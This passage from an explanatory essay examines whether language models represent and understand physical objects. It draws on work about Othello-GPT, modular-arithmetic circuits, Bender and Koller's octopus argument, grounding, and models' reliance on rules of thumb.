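| Behaviour | Using it helps the model answer reliably about balances, bags and shelves | Vary the setting and wording |
| Role | It is part of the mechanism that produces those answers | Steer or patch it |

The first condition is easy to meet. Yetman measures it as mutual information,

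I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Take the invented probe that detected only machines. Half of the objects were heavy, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Of the machines, 90% were heavy, and of the other things 10%, so knowing whether something is a machine leaves 0.47 bits. The machine detector therefore carries 0.53 bits of information about weight, although it has nothing to do with weight as such.

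The other conditions rule out most such cases. Yetman compares a representation to a street map of Toronto. Someone who uses the map to soak up spilled milk is not using it as a map. The map also carries information about the printer's ink, but a driver's actions do not depend on that information, so the map does not represent the ink.

Many philosophers add that a representation must explain a system's success at a task. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams applies this idea to models whose activations match the arrangement of colours or cities. Such matches are common and may be accidental. Distances in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids, but the match would not explain how the frog catches flies. Williams therefore asks whether the model's processing depends on the relations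 between its activations, and whether the model does better at its task when those relations match the world more closely.

Some evidence supports the first part. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), whose work Williams discusses, found a vector that a model adds when it goes from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

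Yetman thinks a system can represent something without using it successfully, because a driver who holds a map upside down will reliably get lost but still has a map. By that standard, a model that read its weight direction backwards, and always called anvils lighter than feathers, would still represent weight. The two accounts rarely lead to different conclusions about real experiments, since both require an intervention that changes the output in a way that fits the supposed content. On both accounts, it is also better to test across several tasks, because a representation of weight should help with any question where weight matters, just as a map helps with any route through the city. Swapping "France" for "China" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to meeting this standard, because it changed the answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

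Ronge and colleagues start from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben's definition, under which part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input, and if changing it changes the concept's role in the output. A feature that tracked only the spelling of "brick" could pass a careless test of both conditions, because it would be active on most sentences about bricks, and strengthening it would produce the word. To exclude such a feature, researchers have to use input that describes a brick without naming it, and show that the intervention changes something other than the word, such as which pan of the balance goes down.

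### Three tiers of understanding

A model can represent a brick without understanding it. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and divide it into three tiers according to what the model connects.

**Conceptual understanding** means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The evidence for it is a feature that activates on many descriptions of the thing, seldom activates strongly on anything else, and affects the model's output. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

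**State-of-the-world understanding** connects things to facts about them, which may be lasting, such as the bridge's location, or may change as a text goes on. Showing that a model understands changing facts requires evidence that it updates its representation of them and uses that representation, as Othello-GPT does with its board.

**Principled understanding** connects many facts through one rule. To show that a model has it, researchers must find a mechanism in the model that computes the answers, including those for cases that were not in its training data.

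The best example of the third tier comes from arithmetic. In a study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Nanda and other colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112. The model first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

The researchers found that the model was treating numbers as angles on a circle. The number a becomes an angle of 360° × a/113, and the model combines two angles with the school formula

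cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and its counterpart for the sine. For 55 + 71, the angles are 175.2° and 226.2°, which add up to 401.4°. That is one full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13, and 13 is the right answer. The model does this on five circles at once, turning at different speeds, because neighbouring answers are hard to tell apart on a single circle. The team also disabled this mechanism and, separately, everything else. The comparison showed that the mechanism formed gradually while the model still relied on memory, and that the memorised answers faded later.

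No one has shown anything as clear for a physical rule in a general language model. Han and colleagues found neurons that matter for both floating and bouncing, but not a calculation that anyone could write down. The arithmetic model was also tiny, and it was trained on one task with a penalty that favoured simple solutions.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish such "crystallized" principles, fixed during training, from "fluid" understanding, the ability to discover a new rule from a few examples. The arithmetic model is evidence only of the crystallized kind, because its method could not change after training. They argue that a fixed method can still amount to understanding, even in a model that is poor at discovering new rules.

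A sceptic may accept that Othello-GPT's activations contain the board and still deny that the model understands it. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a climate simulation. Jet streams form in it, and a suitable classifier could locate them, but nobody thinks the simulation understands jet streams. They offer three replies:

- Linear probes can read the board, so the model stores it in an orderly form.
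- The directions for neighbouring squares lie close together, in a rough copy of the grid.
- Editing the board changes the moves.

The first two replies are fairly weak, since linear probes can also succeed on random networks, and some of the grid appeared even with random projections of the moves. The third is much stronger evidence that the model uses the board, but it does not answer the sceptic's objection. If someone moved the jet stream in a climate simulation, the simulated storms would move too. This suggests that a system can contain a usable representation of something without understanding it, unless understanding just means having such a representation and using it well.

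### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that no amount of text can teach a system what words mean. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them, which is usually about something outside language. A model that receives only the expressions, they argue, has no way to work out what speakers intend.

Their illustration is an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and listens to two English speakers exchanging messages. It is brilliant at statistics and learns to predict their replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It handles small talk well. But when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult, it can only send vague praise, and when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot give useful advice. It also could not tell a coconut from a mango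 if someone put both in front of it.

The argument contains a claim about meaning and a prediction that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". When Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, so the example no longer supports the prediction. The claim about meaning could still be true, because a system might give excellent advice about sticks without its words referring to sticks.

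*The Vector Grounding Problem*, by Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), discusses an older, related puzzle from Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary and finds only symbols that lead to other symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. They argue that the one at issue is referential grounding, which concerns whether an internal state is about bricks, not whether it is tied to seeing or lifting them.

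One reply to the octopus argument is that text mirrors the structure of the world, so a model that learns the structure of text also learns much of the structure of the world. Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested this with GPT-3, which was trained only on text. They gave it 60 examples of colour codes paired with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they scrambled the pairs. To rule out memorisation, they also rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a new code but the relations between colours stayed the same. The right name was then among the top three answers 36% of the time.

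Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, cite this as evidence that the model has a structured space of colours that a few examples can connect to something new. The octopus might similarly need to see only a few objects to work out the rest. But in the rotated test, the same relations fitted both the true codes and the rotated ones, so the relations alone cannot determine which colour "red" refers to. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure is not enough by itself and combine it with other conditions.

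One of those is a causal connection. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model's activations, though this causal chain is longer than the one in human vision. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representation doesn't require the thing represented to be a direct cause. For example, a barometer indicates a coming storm because a fall in air pressure affects both. Williams is less confident about such chains because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

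Goldstein and Levinstein's most interesting reply is that a capable octopus could form hypotheses about what is producing the messages, much as scientists infer particles they cannot see. They cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained transformers on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. The models' activations encoded the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far, in the geometric arrangement that theory predicts. The hidden processes were simple and artificial, so the result shows that next-token training can produce such inferences, but not whether it does so for physical objects such as coconuts.

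Finally, many current models also receive images, and some control robots. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the octopus argument, even if correct, applies to fewer and fewer systems. Coelho Mollo and Millière think images matter less, because learning which pictures go with which captions is again learning a pattern in data. They hold that a text-only model can be grounded and that a model with images may not be. Text-only versions of Qwen3 gave more human-like sensory ratings than the versions that accept images, which fits their view fairly well.

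Researchers could make the dispute more concrete by giving a text-only model an unfamiliar sensor's readings for a few named objects, then asking it to identify other objects from their readings alone. Success would show that the model can connect its words to things from only a few examples, as the structural reply predicts. If it needed as many examples as a model that had never read about the objects, the octopus argument would look much stronger. Neither result would satisfy someone who holds that words must be connected to things before the test begins.

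### Features of text or features of things

A different objection is that models' features, though rich and usable, are features of text. People write about cities in ways that reflect where the cities are. A model could represent only these patterns and still have activations that resemble a map. Williams points out that the resemblance to the world would then be a side effect, and that the resemblance to language would explain the model's success.

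These explanations are easier to separate when the text and the world disagree. People probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to bring them closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals, and separately to bring them closer to the pairs that occur together most often. Whichever change improves the model's performance more shows whether the model relies on a match with the world or with language.

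Chen and colleagues (2023) ran half of this experiment. They fitted probes for latitude and longitude to two small models, then pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations closer to the true coordinates helped only slightly. As Williams notes, the team did not try the same with patterns of word use, so the result does not show which explanation is correct.

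What counts as better performance also depends on how a model was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. "Warsaw" would now be false, but it would still be the most likely word to follow "The capital of Poland is", so a model trained only to predict text would perform well by predicting it. Many models are then trained further to favour answers that people rate as helpful and honest. Williams argues, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, that this gives a model's internal states a task that concerns the world, because the training discourages false answers for being false. The argument is reasonable but limited, because raters can only reward what seems true to them, and they check few facts about physical objects. A model trained only on text could also represent the world as a means of predicting what people write about it.

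The useful test cases for physical objects are those where common phrases conflict with the facts. Writers often mention heavy hearts, but a human heart weighs much less than a brick. If a "heavy" direction scored hearts as heavier than bricks even in a sentence about organs on a laboratory scale, it would be tracking the phrase rather than the weight. The difference vectors for possible and impossible events passed a test of this type, though the test did not involve a law of nature.

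### Parrots, tables and rules of thumb

The last group of objections concerns how models reach their answers. Bender and colleagues (2021) called language models "stochastic parrots" that stitch together pieces of text they have observed. Yetman notes that this can be read as a description of the models' task, which nobody disputes, or as a claim that they perform it by looking up stored sequences. The description does not imply the claim, since, as Goldstein and Levinstein argue, representing some physics may be a good way to predict the next word of a physics textbook.

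The claim that a model has only memorised its training data is the easiest to test, because memorised answers don't cover new cases. Othello-GPT made legal moves even in the quarter of the game tree that was missing from its training data.

Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is harder to refute because it allows for new cases. Yetman gives the example of a translator that sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. The translator has never seen "kitty", but "kitty" shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so it answers *chaton*, the French for "kitten". Yetman replies that a system that sorts inputs by shared features already represents those features. This is true, but the features here are pairs of letters, so the translator could also confuse words with similar spellings and unrelated meanings, such as "coffee" and "coffin". The reply supports the claim that such a system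 represents something, but Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only text.

The strongest objection to crediting models with understanding is that they rely on many rules of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz report that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate, around 92, with separate calculations of the last digit. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that Othello-GPT uses many narrow rules alongside its representation of the board, including some that favour moves typical of the late game. The "removed" tag in the boxes task is a similar shortcut. The dispute about the taxi model shows that even a model with a good internal map can produce impossible turns when it loses track of its location.

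Whether a rule of thumb excludes representation depends on how widely the rule works. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who reaches her children's school by taking every right turn. She needs no map, but an observer who saw only that she arrived could not tell whether she was using one. The observer could tell if a road were blocked or Maha were in a different city, because her rule would then fail. Similarly, BERT often judged that one sentence followed from another if the two used the same words. This rule worked on standard tests but failed on sentences chosen to break it.

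Beckmann and Queloz think a model can both rely on rules of thumb and have understanding. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control, ranging from reciting text to applying general principles. A bad mechanism can therefore override a good one, as in a case they cite where researchers found a circuit that processes the logical form of an argument correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises were implausible.

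Merullo and colleagues (2025) partly separated the mechanisms for recall and reasoning by distinguishing model weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed recitation and factual recall but largely preserved logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text. If this holds for physical objects, a model may store a brick's weight and the rule for a balance in quite different ways, and evidence that it has memorised the weight would do little to show whether it has learned the rule.

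Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model that usually answers correctly should not be trusted as much as a person with the same record, because its next answer may come from a worse mechanism. Researchers could test which mechanism a model uses to judge whether objects float. If it compares weight with volume, it should handle a heavy log and a small coin as well as it handles a rubber duck and an iron chain, and disabling that comparison should impair all four answers. If it relies on a collection of rules of thumb, disabling any one of them would affect only some of the answers, and researchers could predict which objects the model would get wrong, as Tang and colleagues did with the boxes.
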